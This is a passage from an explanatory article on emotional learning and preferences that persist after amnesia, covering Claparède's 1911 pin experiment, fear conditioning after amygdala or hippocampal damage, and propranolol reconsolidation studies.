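# Emotional Learning and Preferences That Outlast the Memory of What Caused Them

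## What is forgotten, what remains, and how each is tested

People can go on fearing, liking or avoiding something after they have completely forgotten the experience that taught them to. In the best-known example, the doctor Édouard Claparède reported in 1911 that he had used a hidden pin to prick a woman with severe amnesia. She later would not take his hand, although she could not say whether she had met him.

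Much of what psychologists know about such effects comes from patients with amnesia. A healthy man who dislikes a colleague after a quarrel usually remembers the quarrel, so an observer cannot tell whether the dislike persists by itself or he works it out afresh from the memory. In *The Covert Learning of Affective Valence*, Tranel and Damasio (1993) argued that memory for facts will contaminate the result in anyone in whom it is normal or only partly damaged. They worked with Boswell, a patient whose brain injury had severely impaired his ability to learn new facts of every kind.

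### Declarative and non-declarative memory

Declarative memory is memory that a person can state. It includes memory for facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and for episodes, which are particular events the person lived through. Episodic memory is the recollection of an episode as something one experienced oneself. A person can know about an event in their own life without having an episodic memory of it. For example, a woman may know that a dog bit her when she was two because her parents told her so, but have no episodic memory of the bite.

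Non-declarative memory is a collection of abilities through which experience has lasting effects on behaviour or bodily response without recollection. *Conscious and Unconscious Memory Systems* (2015) lists habits, skills, simple conditioning and priming (quicker or easier handling of something recently encountered), and links the various kinds of memory to different parts of the brain. Squire (2009), in *Memory and Brain Systems*, classes most learning about what is good or bad as non-declarative. In his example, a child who is knocked down by a large dog may keep both a stable memory of the event and a long-lasting fear of dogs, which she experiences as part of her personality rather than as a memory. In his account, the memory and the fear form in parallel, so losing one need not remove the other.

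The distinction grew out of work with a patient known as H.M. When he was 27, surgeons removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could form almost no lasting memories of new events. His intelligence was largely intact, he could hold a number in mind briefly as well as others his age, and he still remembered his childhood. He could also learn new skills such as mirror drawing, which means tracing a shape while seeing it only in a mirror. According to *Learning to remember*, a review of research on infant memory, psychologists did not at first appreciate what this implied, because they regarded motor memory as a special and less cognitive case.

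The structures H.M. lost included much of the hippocampus, a part of the inner temporal lobe that people need to form new declarative memories. The hippocampus seems to help store these memories only temporarily. Squire reports that damage limited to it also impairs memories from up to a few years before the injury but usually spares older ones. He infers that the outer layers of the brain gradually take over storage.

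The amygdala, which lies next to the hippocampus, is important for learning what is threatening or rewarding. Researchers have traced how it does this most closely in rats that hear a tone and then receive a shock to the foot. Signals about the tone reach one part of the amygdala, the lateral nucleus, by a direct route through the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain) and an indirect route through the hearing areas of the cortex. They are thought to converge there with signals about the shock. Another part, the central nucleus, sends signals to the many areas that produce the symptoms of fear, and after training the tone alone triggers these symptoms. According to Squire, most researchers believe that the lasting change happens in the amygdala itself, but they have found this hard to establish with certainty. The amygdala also strengthens declarative memory, which is why people tend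 to remember upsetting events better than dull ones. In a healthy brain, a frightening episode therefore usually leaves both a fear and an unusually good memory of its cause.

Some researchers dispute that the hippocampus supports only conscious memory. Hannula, Minor and Slabbekoorn (2023), in *Conscious awareness and memory systems in the brain*, review evidence that it binds the elements of an experience together even without conscious awareness. *Hippocampus Is Place of Interaction between Unconscious and Conscious Memories* goes further and proposes an unconscious form of episodic memory. If they are right, hippocampal damage removes some unconscious memory too, and a person with a healthy hippocampus may carry traces of an episode that she cannot report. It is therefore safer to define forgetting by what a person can recollect when tested than by which part of the brain is damaged.

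### Amnesia and its causes

Anterograde amnesia is the inability to form lasting new declarative memories after a brain injury or illness. Retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before the injury, often accompanies it but need not be severe. A patient with anterograde amnesia may have ordinary perception and intelligence and hold a normal conversation, but soon afterwards have no idea that it took place. *Subjective experience of ‘Stream of Consciousness Impairment’ in three patients* (2026) describes three patients at a hospital in Toulouse who said they felt as if they had just woken up. One of them realised that he was in a room but had no sense of having been there before.

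Three causes of memory loss matter most here. The first is direct damage to the hippocampus and neighbouring regions, typically from stroke, encephalitis (inflammation of the brain) or lack of oxygen (Schacter, 1992, *Implicit knowledge*). The second is Korsakoff's syndrome, which results from a deficiency of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually after long heavy drinking. The worst damage tends to be in the diencephalon, a region near the centre of the brain that is connected to the hippocampus. The third is Alzheimer's disease, which attacks the hippocampal region early and then spreads, so memory for recent events usually fails first, followed by language and judgement.

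The cause of a patient's memory loss limits what a researcher can conclude. Patients with damage confined to both hippocampi are rare, but their results are fairly direct evidence of what the hippocampus does. Alzheimer's disease is common and matters much more in practice, but if a patient with it fails to learn a preference, damage in any of several parts of the brain could be responsible.

### Three things that can outlast an episode

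A conditioned response is a reaction that someone learns to a neutral signal, such as a tone or a coloured slide, by experiencing it together with something pleasant or painful. The reaction may be purely bodily. It can last a long time, though it normally weakens if the signal keeps appearing and nothing follows. Researchers measure it by presenting the signal alone.

An evaluation is a disposition to treat a particular person or thing as good or bad. Its object can be complicated, such as a man with a certain face and manner. It can affect many kinds of behaviour, such as approaching someone, asking them for a favour or giving an opinion of them when asked. It need not produce any feeling until the person or thing turns up again. A preference is a comparison of two evaluations, and an experimenter observes a preference when a patient picks one photograph over another. Experimenters can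 test evaluations days or weeks after the encounter, and they tested Boswell's after a week.

A mood is a felt emotional state that lasts for a time. Unlike the other two, it needs no object, so a person can be sad without being sad about anything. Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010), in *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, used film clips to induce moods in patients with hippocampal damage. According to NEJM's summary for clinicians, they rated the patients' emotional state before each set of clips and at intervals up to 20–30 minutes afterwards. The time scale is minutes, and the natural way to measure a mood is to ask people repeatedly how they feel.

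A mood is easy to mistake for a learned preference. Someone in a low mood may rate every face in a series as unpleasant without having learned anything about any of them. In the review *Emotion-based learning*, Turnbull, Bowman and colleagues (2014) distinguish feelings that come from an object's features from those that come from background mood or another unrelated source. One way to separate them is to show a patient two faces at once and ask which they prefer. A bad mood should make both seem worse about equally, so a consistent choice between them suggests an evaluation of the faces themselves.

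### How researchers establish that something is forgotten

Memory tests differ in how much help they give the patient. In free recall, the experimenter asks a question without hints, such as "What happened this morning?" In cued recall, the question includes a hint, such as "Did you meet someone in a white coat?" In a recognition test, the experimenter shows the patient something she has encountered before, mixed with things she has not. In the forced-choice version, she must pick one even if she feels that she is guessing.

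Failing to recall something freely is weak evidence that it has been forgotten, because a person may still recognise it. Most people have been unable to produce a name and then picked it out at once from a list. The same can happen in amnesia. Turnbull and colleagues describe SL, a man with profound amnesia after a stroke. Across 40 exposures to a set of word pairs, such as "rose" with "bag", he never recalled a pair, but he did remarkably well when asked only to recognise them. If the researchers had tested only recall, they would have concluded that he had kept nothing of the pairs.

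A patient's denial is not conclusive either, because some people say "no" unless they are confident, and what they report depends on how sure they think they ought to be. Schacter discusses this problem mainly for perception, where psychologists contrast subjective measures (what people say they noticed) with objective ones (whether they can choose correctly when forced to). The evidence for unconscious perception can look strong or almost non-existent, depending largely on which measure one accepts.

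He also points out that researchers have used forced choice to test for both unconscious and conscious knowledge. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex deny seeing a light but point to it correctly, and researchers take their good guesses as a sign of *unconscious* knowledge. In work on people who cannot recognise familiar faces, researchers have taken guesses at chance level as a sign that *conscious* knowledge is absent. So a good score on forced-choice recognition is ambiguous. It may come from recollection, a vague sense of familiarity, or the disposition under study, since a patient may guess that she has seen a face before because she likes it. Turnbull and colleagues consider an explanation of this last kind for SL, that each correct pair had perhaps acquired a good feeling. A score at chance is much less ambiguous if the test was long enough.

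The most convincing pattern is therefore a clear lasting effect in someone who performs at chance on forced-choice recognition of the same material. Squire cites experiments with words in which severely amnesic patients showed fully normal priming but could not tell the words they had seen from new ones. The wording of the instruction matters. Patients who have recently read MOTEL and then see MOT will complete it as MOTEL as often as healthy people do if the experimenter asks for the first word that comes to mind. If the experimenter asks them to use MOT to help them remember a word from the list, healthy people do better.

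### Chance level

Someone guessing between two options will be right half the time on average. Suppose a patient sees ten pairs of photographs, each showing one person she has met and one stranger, and picks the right person eight times. Someone guessing would do at least this well about 5.5% of the time, because 56 of the 1,024 equally likely outcomes of ten guesses contain eight or more correct answers. If she gets 80 right out of 100, the proportion is the same, but fewer than one in a billion people guessing would do as well.

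Short tests can also miss memory that is present, which is the more serious problem for claims about forgetting. A patient might recognise faces well enough to be right 70% of the time. By the usual convention, her score counts as above chance only if guessing would do as well less than 5% of the time. On ten pairs she would need nine correct, which she would get in only about 15% of tests. In the other 85%, a careless reader might conclude that she recognised nobody. On 100 pairs she would need 59 correct, and would almost always get them.

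These figures assume that the choices are independent. A hundred choices between the same two faces may only measure one preference a hundred times, and the patient may have had that preference from the start. A careful experimenter therefore varies which person plays the pleasant part, or finds out beforehand which faces the patient likes.

### Measuring what remains

Forced choice can also measure evaluations if the experimenter asks "Whom would you like best?" instead of "Whom have you met?" This works well with amnesic patients because they don't have to explain their choices and the experimenter can compare the results with chance. It doesn't measure the strength of a preference, because a patient who slightly prefers one face will choose it as reliably as a patient who strongly prefers it.

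Ratings on a scale measure how strong a feeling or preference is, and they are nearly indispensable for moods, since nobody else can observe how sad a person feels. Comparing them requires the patient to use the scale the same way each time. Amnesia may help a little, because a patient who has forgotten her first rating cannot adjust her second to match it.

Skin conductance can be measured without an answer from the patient. Sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better, and electrodes on the hand pick up small changes that people can hardly control. Schacter describes an experiment by Bauer with a patient who could no longer recognise familiar faces. The patient looked at a face while Bauer read out a series of names, and his skin responded most strongly to the correct one, although he had no idea whose face it was. But skin conductance can rise after fright, delight or, as with the names,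 a match, so a rise alone does not show fear or pleasure. Studies of conditioned fear therefore compare responses to two similar signals, one that came with something unpleasant and one that did not.

### Double dissociation, and what one patient can prove

A patient with brain damage may be unable to recall a series of slides but still sweat at the one that came with a loud noise. Recall and fear may depend on different systems, or recall may simply be harder, so that a damaged brain fails at it first. Ruling out the second explanation also requires a patient who can recall the slides but does not sweat. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs one ability and spares another, while a different injury does the reverse. Difficulty alone cannot explain it, since recall would have to be both harder and easier than the fear response.

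*Double dissociation of conditioning and declarative knowledge relative to the amygdala and hippocampus in humans* (Bechara and colleagues, 1995) describes three patients with different brain damage. One, with damage to the amygdala on both sides, learned which sights and sounds came with the unpleasant stimulus but acquired no conditioned response to them. Another, with damage to the hippocampus on both sides, acquired the conditioned response but did not learn which sights and sounds came with the stimulus. A third, with both kinds of damage, acquired neither the response nor the knowledge.

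Like the third patient, Boswell had damage to both amygdalae and both hippocampi, but he could still come to favour people who had treated him well. This suggests that an evaluation of a person can form without the brain structures that conditioned fear requires, which gives some reason, beyond convenience, to treat the two separately. The comparison is loose, though, because the patients did different tasks and their injuries differed in other ways.

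Researchers dispute how much a double dissociation proves. *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) cites a long line of work on simulated networks in which damage produced double dissociations even though the networks had no separate components in any strong sense. The safer conclusion is that two abilities can fail independently, which does not imply that each has its own component in the brain.

Many of these findings rest on one patient or a handful, partly because the injuries are so rare. There is also a principled reason to study patients individually. No two injuries are identical, and as *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology* (2025) notes, a group's average score may describe only some of its members, or none. Each case must then meet a stricter standard. *Selective Metaphor Impairments After Left, Not Right, Hemisphere Injury*, a study of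 language after brain damage, requires a patient to do badly on one task and score in the normal range on the other, and separately tests whether the gap between the two scores is larger than expected in healthy people.

One patient who meets that standard is enough to show that an emotional effect does not require recollection of the episode that caused it. But one case cannot show how often this happens, and researchers are more likely to write up a striking case than a dull one. SL, for example, learned to choose well in a gambling game that he could not remember playing, and did at least as well as healthy people. Turnbull and colleagues report that when Gutbrod and colleagues gave the game to eleven other amnesic patients, two developed a preference and nine stayed at chance.

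## Claparède's hidden pin, 1911

Édouard Claparède (1873–1940) was a Swiss doctor and psychologist who spent most of his career at the University of Geneva. From 1906 he studied a woman with Korsakoff's syndrome who lived in the Bel-Air asylum near the city. She was 47 and had been ill for about six years. She could name the capitals of Europe and do sums in her head, and her older memories were intact. But after five years in the asylum she did not know where she was, and she did not recognise the doctors she saw every day or a nurse who had looked after her for six months.

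This mixture is typical of the syndrome. Sergei Korsakoff, the Russian psychiatrist who described it in the 1880s, wrote that a patient can reason well, make jokes and play chess, so a visitor may notice nothing wrong until after a long conversation. The same patient may not know whether he has had dinner, and may spend hours rereading one page.

A 1907 paper by Claparède reports experiments on how the woman learned. His later paper, *Recognition et moïïté* (1911), contains the story of the pin. It appeared in *Archives de psychologie*, a journal he had founded with his cousin and edited. English-speaking readers mostly know the paper through Rapaport's translation in *Organization and Pathology of Thought* (1951), a collection of older European writings on thinking.

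### The savings experiments of 1907

Before the pin experiment, Claparède had already looked for signs that the woman retained something of what she forgot. He borrowed a method from the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who had memorized long lists of nonsense syllables in the 1880s, testing only himself. Ebbinghaus learned a list until he could recite it, waited, and then learned it again. If relearning took less effort, he must have retained something, even if he couldn't recite a single syllable beforehand.

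The saving is the difference between the effort of learning and the effort of relearning, divided by the effort of learning. Someone who needs 20 readings to learn a list and 13 to relearn it has saved 7 out of 20, or 35%. Ebbinghaus saved about a third of his time after one day and about a fifth after a month.

The method suits amnesia because the patient can relearn the list without remembering that she has seen it before. Claparède used it and found that his patient had retained some of what she had learned, although she did not remember learning it. His paper is one of the earliest experimental demonstrations of non-declarative memory, which Schacter calls implicit knowledge.

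A saving can overstate how much of a list a patient has retained, because people also get better at learning lists in general. Suppose a patient needs 20 readings to learn her first list and 13 to relearn it a week later, but by then would need only 14 to learn a new list. Six of the seven readings she saved come from practice at learning lists. To measure what she has retained of the first list, the experimenter has to compare relearning it with learning a new list of the same difficulty.

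Later researchers have found similar results with other neutral material. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of work on unconscious learning, describes studies of artificial grammars, in which people look at strings of letters that follow hidden rules and then judge whether new strings follow the same rules. People can often do this better than chance without being able to state the rules. Amnesic patients perform normally on such indirect tests, and one study suggests that patients with early Alzheimer's disease also learn this way. So a person does not need to be frightened or hurt to learn something she cannot recollect. Claparède's pin added an unpleasant event and a change in how the woman treated him.

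### The pin and her explanation

Claparède wanted to know whether she would retain a strong, emotional impression better than a neutral one, so he hid a pin between his fingers and pricked her hand with it. A few minutes later she had forgotten the pain, as quickly as she forgot everything else. Emotion strengthens conscious memory in healthy people, but it did not help this woman consciously remember being hurt.

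When he reached for her hand again, however, she pulled it back at once, without knowing why. He asked for a reason, and she asked, flustered, whether a person didn't have the right to take her hand away. When he pressed her, she asked whether he might have a pin hidden in his hand. He asked why she suspected him of wanting to prick her, and she answered that the idea had gone through her mind, or that people sometimes have pins hidden in their hands. She never accepted that the idea was a memory.

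She mentioned a pin before Claparède did. He had asked why she withdrew her hand, without suggesting what she might be afraid of. People very rarely hide pins in their hands, so she is unlikely to have guessed this by chance. Apparently, she had retained some information about the object that hurt her, and it came to mind once he insisted on an answer.

Her answers also changed as the questions went on. She first cited a right she would have had whatever her reasons, then voiced a suspicion about the doctor. When he challenged the suspicion, she either disowned it as a passing thought or supported it with a general remark about people. That remark would be a poor reason to refuse an ordinary doctor's handshake. It sounds reasonable only to someone who knows, as she did not, what this doctor had done.

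### How later versions changed the story

Writers have retold the experiment many times, and the details vary. Turnbull and colleagues write that the pin was in Claparède's palm and that the patient refused to shake hands the next day, but they don't mention her explanation. *Unconscious knowledge* gives no interval but includes a firmer version of her explanation, in which she claims it was well known that people sometimes hide pins in their hands. In another common version, Claparède greets her every day and she never shows any sign of recognizing him. He then pricks her, and the next day she only hesitates. In some versions the pin is a tack.

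In his own account, Claparède seems to describe both times he reached for her hand as part of the same visit. He doesn't mention a next day. The only interval he gives is the few minutes it took her to forget the pain, and he then goes straight on to the second attempt.

A day's delay would make the case much stronger. A pinprick can still sting after several minutes, and a woman with a sore hand has reason to protect it even if she has learned nothing. She might also notice the sore spot and work out that something sharp had caused it. Neither explanation is very plausible after a night's sleep. The next-day version is therefore evidence of a lasting aversion, while Claparède's is evidence only that the aversion outlasted her memory of the prick, which could mean just a few minutes in someone who forgot things so quickly.

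Leaving out her explanation changes the story in a different way, because the explanation shows that she had a correct idea of what might be wrong but no sense of where she got it. Without it, she seems to avoid the hand with no idea why, and the case looks like a pure example of emotion without memory.

### "Me-ness"

Claparède was more interested in that last point than in the aversion. He used the word *moïité*, which Rapaport's volume renders as "me-ness", for the feeling that an experience belongs to oneself. He thought that an idea becomes a memory only when it comes with this feeling. His patient kept some impressions, but when one of them surfaced, she had no feeling that it was hers.

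Claparède explained this by distinguishing connections between ideas from connections between an idea and the self. He thought his patient formed only the first kind for recent events. The sight of an outstretched hand could therefore bring a pin to mind automatically, but she could not deliberately recall the event because nothing connected it to her.

As further evidence for this, he describes reading to her from a newspaper. Three minutes later she remembered nothing of it, not even that anyone had read to her, but certain questions could draw out details of what she had heard. She took these details for passing thoughts, or for something she had just imagined or worked out. This supports his theory better than the pin does, because the reading involved no pain and left no sore spot to reason from.

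The theory drew heavily on the work of the French psychologist Pierre Janet, who explained some kinds of amnesia as a failure to bring memories together into a personal consciousness. Janet worked largely with patients whose symptoms had no known injury as their cause. In one case from this literature, a man insisted that he had no memory and behaved as far as possible as if that were true, although his doctors could easily show that he had forgotten nothing. Such a case could easily suggest that amnesic patients have the memories but cannot recognize them as their own.

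The step is harder to justify for Claparède's patient. She had brain damage, and much of what happened to her probably left no usable record. Evidence for this comes from the severely amnesic patients Squire describes, who could not tell words they had seen from new ones. If they had kept the words and lacked only the feeling that the memories were their own, they should have done better, because they could have chosen whichever words came to mind most easily, just as Claparède's patient came up with the pin. A lack of me-ness may describe the fragments that surfaced, but it does not explain why there were so few.

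It also doesn't explain why her older memories were unaffected. She recognised those as her own, so she had not lost the general ability to feel that a memory was hers. Whatever had gone wrong must have affected how she took in new events, and "me-ness" describes the result without explaining the cause.

Still, a much later case suggests that the feeling Claparède described can be lost on its own. *Making the case that episodic recollection is attributable to operations occurring at retrieval* discusses R.B., a patient who for a time could bring scenes from his past to mind without feeling that they were his. He had to infer from a scene's content that it probably came from his own life, and he was often right. The paper proposes that a separate process in the brain acts on a memory as it is retrieved and produces the sense of reliving it. Claparède's theory would allow for content without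 a sense of ownership, but R.B. could recall far more than the woman in Geneva.

R.B. also illustrates Claparède's distinction between three ways of recognising something from the past: remembering, inferring and knowing. A man who finds an old train ticket in his coat may remember the journey. He may not remember it but infer from the ticket that he made it. Or he may simply know that he made it, without recalling it or working it out. R.B. relied on inference. Claparède's patient reasoned about what people in general might have in their hands, but she never inferred that somebody had pricked her.

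This part of the paper has held up better than the pin episode has as evidence. Psychologists still distinguish remembering an event from merely knowing about it, and Claparède saw that a theory of conscious memory needs some account of the self as well as of storage.

### How much one refusal proves

*Unconscious knowledge* says that none of the many later studies of amnesia shows an unconscious memory system as vividly as Claparède's experiment. That may be true, but the experiment consists of one woman withdrawing her hand on one occasion. Claparède does not report how often she refused a handshake before he pricked her. He also did not test whether she would refuse the hand of a doctor who had never hurt her. Pain can make people jumpy for a while, so she might have pulled away from anyone.

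Claparède also knew that he had pricked the patient and what he hoped to find. He may have offered his hand a little too slowly or watched her face too closely, and she may have noticed, since Korsakoff patients can be good at reading faces. He could have avoided this problem by having a colleague who didn't know which doctor had used the pin offer her a hand instead.

A better version of the test would not have needed any equipment. Suppose five doctors each shake a patient's hand, one of them pricks her, and the next day all five offer their hands again. If she refuses exactly one of them at random, she has a one in five chance of refusing the right one. If three patients are tested this way, with a different doctor holding the pin each time, and all three refuse only the right man, the chance of this happening by luck is one in 125. Comparing the doctors would also control for jumpiness,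 which should affect all five handshakes equally. Studies of conditioned fear compare two signals for much the same reason.

The case does support the claim that a person can act on an aversion without being able to report what caused it. Claparède asked her directly and repeatedly, and her answers never included the cause. Even this limited claim depends on accepting his report and ruling out the sore hand as an explanation.

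The episode is much weaker evidence that she had no conscious memory of the pin. *Unconscious knowledge* warns that the main difficulty in this field is telling implicit memory apart from explicit memory that comes to mind involuntarily, and adds that amnesia researchers have examined their methods less thoroughly than those who study artificial grammars. The patient's remark about pins illustrates this difficulty. It may have been a fragment of ordinary memory that came to mind without its context, and she may have withdrawn her hand because that fragment, or a vaguer version of it, had already occurred to her.

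Claparède could have tested this with a forced choice, by showing her a pin, a pencil and a key and asking her to guess which had hurt her. A patient who had kept only an aversion to the hand would choose the pin about a third of the time. This woman would probably have chosen correctly, since she had mentioned pins without prompting.

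## Fear that remains when the learning is forgotten

Laboratory studies of fear avoid several weaknesses of Claparède's pin experiment. The experimenter repeats the unpleasant event many times and compares people's responses to the signal that goes with it with their responses to a similar signal that is safe.

### How fear conditioning works

In *The human amygdala in threat learning and extinction*, Meijer, Carpino and colleagues (2026) conditioned fear in healthy volunteers and measured it by skin conductance. The volunteers saw pictures of snakes for 0.8 seconds each. One snake came with a mild shock half the time, delivered in the picture's last tenth of a second, and another never came with a shock. The next picture followed eight to ten seconds later, which gave skin conductance time to settle. Leaving out half the shocks gave the researchers trials on which any extra sweating had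 to be a response to the picture.

The researchers then stopped the shocks, and the response to the threatening snake faded over several trials, a process psychologists call extinction. Three shocks without warning brought the response back, so a person who has stopped sweating at a signal may still retain some of what they learned about it.

Meijer and colleagues also fitted a standard mathematical model of learning to these responses. In the model, V is the strength of the learned threat, from 0 to 1. After each trial, V changes by α(λ − V), where λ is 1 if a shock came and 0 if it did not, and α is the person's learning rate. The difference λ − V is the prediction error, or how far the outcome was from what the person had learned to expect. With a learning rate of 0.3, three shocks in a row raise V from 0 to 0.3, then 0.51, then about 0.66; the first shock raises it the most because it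 is the most surprising.

### Three patients with different injuries

In their 1995 study, Bechara and colleagues gave this kind of test to the three patients introduced earlier, who had damage to the amygdala, the hippocampus or both. They showed slides of several colours and sounded a very loud boat horn after one colour. In a second version, they used tones instead of slides. Afterwards they asked the patients factual questions, such as which colours they had seen and which one the horn had followed.

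The patient with amygdala damage learned the facts but acquired no conditioned response. She had Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition that can destroy the amygdala on both sides and leave the hippocampus intact. She did sweat when the horn sounded, so her skin could respond normally and the noise still startled her. The patient with hippocampal damage acquired the conditioned response, sweating at the right colour, but could not name the colour afterwards.

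The third patient acquired neither the response nor the knowledge. This result is weaker evidence for the double dissociation, because a large injury might well impair both abilities anyway.

The evidence for each half of the dissociation comes from one person, though later descriptions can obscure this. *Phase-Synchronized Stimulus Presentation Augments Contingency Knowledge and Affective Evaluation*, for example, refers to "patients" with each kind of damage. One person's failure to acquire a response is weak evidence, because healthy people sometimes fail too. Meijer and colleagues excluded one volunteer from each of their two experiments, leaving 25 in each, because even without any interference with their brains, those volunteers sweated no more at the threatening snake than at the safe one. Bechara's patient failed with both slides and tones, so one unlucky session probably doesn't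 explain her result, but she might have conditioned poorly even without the damage.

Larger studies have since supported the result for the amygdala. *Impaired acquisition of classically conditioned fear potentiated startle reflexes in humans* (Klumpers, Morgan and colleagues) compared four people with Urbach-Wiethe disease with ten healthy people. The four had damage only to the basolateral amygdala, the part that receives signals from the senses. They acquired less fear of the signal than the healthy people did, but afterwards they knew equally well what had followed it. *Impaired fear conditioning following unilateral temporal lobectomy in humans* (LaBar, LeDoux and colleagues, 1995) also found weaker conditioning in people who had had part of one temporal lobe surgically removed. This operation usually removes both amygdala and hippocampal tissue, so the study is weak evidence about which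 of the two matters.

Meijer and colleagues studied the amygdala without relying on injuries, by aiming focused ultrasound at it through the skull. Volunteers received the ultrasound while looking at one pair of snakes and sham stimulation while looking at another. The ultrasound slowed learning, most clearly around the third to fifth trials, but the volunteers caught up. When the shocks stopped, fear learned under the ultrasound also faded faster. So a healthy amygdala seems to help people learn fears quickly and keep them longer, but people can acquire at least some fear while it is not working normally.

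Interfering with the amygdala seems to have distorted what volunteers could report as well as how they reacted, so the results do not cleanly separate fear from knowledge. When asked later how likely each snake had been to bring a shock, volunteers overestimated the difference between the threatening and safe snakes they had seen during amygdala stimulation. In the second experiment, ultrasound aimed at the back of the hippocampus did not measurably change the fear or the reports. That supports a special role for the amygdala, but it does not reproduce the second half of Bechara's double dissociation, which would require people to lose the knowledge and keep the fear.

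Research on a different response, the eyeblink, better supports that half. *The Role of Implicit Memory in the Development and Recovery*, a review of research on trauma, describes work by Clark and Squire in which amnesic patients with hippocampal damage readily learned to blink at a signal that came before a puff of air to the eye, but only if the signal was still on when the puff arrived. They failed to learn when there was a short gap between the two. Many real dangers come after their warning signs have ended, so hippocampal damage may prevent some fears from forming.

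In the study by Bechara and colleagues, the patient with hippocampal damage had a fear response but, shortly afterwards, could not state the facts behind it. The researchers measured sweating during the same session in which the patients heard the horn, so the result does not show how long such a response lasts.

### Whether the person must know at the time

People with hippocampal damage can usually hold a fact in mind for several seconds. Bechara's patient could have noticed during the session that a horn followed one colour, sweated in anticipation, and forgotten all this before the questions. In that case, the sweating would have depended on conscious knowledge.

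Researchers disagree about how likely this is. As *Eye Movements Index Implicit Memory Expression in Fear Conditioning* explains, some think conditioning comes from a single process of forming beliefs, so a person has to realise that the signal predicts the shock to become conditioned. Others think conditioning and conscious knowledge are separate processes that usually occur together.

Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt (2014), in *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination*, tested healthy people with signals that were hard to tell apart. Sixteen of them worked out which signal came with the shock, and 18 did not. Only those who worked it out sweated more at that signal. In an earlier experiment with similar signals, however, Schultz and Helmstetter found that people could acquire the sweating response without knowing which signal came with the shock.

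Sevenster and colleagues also measured startle. People blink harder at a sudden loud noise if they are already afraid. Unlike sweating, this stronger blink did not depend on knowing which signal was dangerous. If this is right, skin conductance is a poor measure of fear learned without that knowledge, and Bechara's patient may have had some knowledge when the response appeared. But for the question of what can outlast a memory, it is enough that the patient later lost that knowledge, just as someone who knew a dog was biting them can still be afraid of dogs after forgetting the bite.

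### Weakening the fear and keeping the knowledge

In 2009, Kindt, Soeter and Vervliet reported the opposite result in healthy people, whose fear went away while their knowledge stayed. Their study built on animal research suggesting that recalling a fear can make the memory temporarily unstable. The brain then has to store it again, which is called reconsolidation. A drug that interferes with reconsolidation might weaken the fear permanently. Kindt and her colleagues used propranolol, a heart medicine that blocks some effects of adrenaline and noradrenaline.

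On the first day of the experiment, 60 students learned to expect a shock when they saw a picture of a spider. On the second, one group took propranolol and then saw the picture once without a shock, a second group did the same with a placebo, and a third took propranolol but did not see the picture. On the third day, the second and third groups still blinked harder at a noise, a sign of fear, while they looked at the picture, but the first group did not. The first group still expected a shock as much as the others did, so they knew what the picture had meant.

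Later experiments in the same laboratory appeared to confirm this. *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation* (2017) summarises these experiments, in which people took the drug either 90 minutes before the reminder or straight after it. Unexpected shocks did not bring the fear back, and the effect was still there a month later. In a 2010 study, Soeter and Kindt found that propranolol removed the startle response but did not change skin conductance, which closely matched what people knew. This makes it hard to treat propranolol as having the opposite effect to hippocampal damage, because Bechara and colleagues used skin conductance to measure fear, whereas in the propranolol studies it behaved more like a measure of knowledge.

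The propranolol effect has been hard to reproduce, even for the people who discovered it. Bos, Beckers and Kindt (2014), in *Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation*, repeated the procedure with 44 people and could not reduce their fear. The 2017 experiment also failed to reproduce the effect, whether people saw the reminder in the original setting or in a new one.

In *Modification of Fear Memory by Pharmacological and Behavioural Interventions during Reconsolidation* (2016), propranolol failed to erase a learned fear, but without a placebo group it would have seemed to succeed. Volunteers who took the drug had learned to fear two signals, and the researchers reminded them of only one before testing. At the test, they responded to that signal no more than to a harmless one, and more strongly to the other feared signal. Comparison with people who took a placebo showed that the drug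 had not erased the first fear, and that the difference between the two feared signals came from an unusually strong response to the second.

One explanation for the failures is that a reminder makes a memory unstable only if it is moderately surprising. Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022) tested this with 91 students in *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*. They told the students that a shock would follow one of two images on every other trial, and the first trial had no shock. The next day, a single image without a shock should therefore not have surprised anyone. Two in a row should have caused one prediction error, because the students would have expected a shock after the second, and four should have caused several. Each student saw one, two or four images and then took propranolol. In the original study, which this one closely followed, only the people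 who had a single prediction error lost their fear.

This time there was no sign that a single prediction error made the drug work. The result doesn't clearly refute the earlier finding, because at the start of the third day none of the groups startled more at the dangerous image than at the safe one. The students had become more responsive to the safe image, perhaps because they were no longer sure it was safe. Without a clear difference in the comparison groups, propranolol had little to remove. The students' expectations of a shock also hadn't fallen after the reminder, so the reminder may not have surprised them as intended.

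Stemerding and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly observe in a living person whether a memory has become unstable. Researchers infer it from whether the fear is weaker the next day, so anyone who believes in the effect can explain a failure by saying that the memory never became unstable. *High Trait Anxiety* (2013), which compares six propranolol studies, suggests that the treatment works less well in generally anxious people. Such explanations may be correct, but they help only if they predict which new experiments will succeed.

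Results with patients are somewhat more encouraging. *Verbal manipulations of learning expectancy do not enhance reconsolidation* (2022) describes a study by Brunet and colleagues in which people recalled a traumatic event and then took propranolol or a placebo. A week later, heart rate and skin conductance rose less in the propranolol group when participants heard descriptions of the event. *Modulation of naturalistic maladaptive memories using behavioural and pharmacological reconsolidation-interfering strategies* (2018) combines studies of propranolol and two other drugs for phobias and trauma, and finds an average benefit of about 0.7 standard deviations, though much of that came from one study by Soeter and Kindt.

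Together, the experiments therefore do not establish whether propranolol can remove a fear and leave the knowledge of its cause intact. The patients with amygdala damage are better evidence that people can know a signal is dangerous without responding to it, although these patients never acquired a normal fear.

### Trauma that a head injury has erased

Laboratory fears are mild, and most fade within days. Head injuries provide more serious cases, because a severe blow can leave a person with no memory of the accident or of the days or weeks after it. If emotional learning continues when declarative memory fails, some of these people should develop post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Its symptoms include intrusive memories or distress at reminders, avoidance of anything connected with the event, and constant alertness.

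From the early 1990s, doctors reported individual cases of PTSD in people who could not remember the traumatic event. In 1991, McMillan described a patient with PTSD after a severe head injury, and in 1998, Krikorian and Layton attributed another patient's symptoms to implicit memory. These reports show that this can happen, but not how often.

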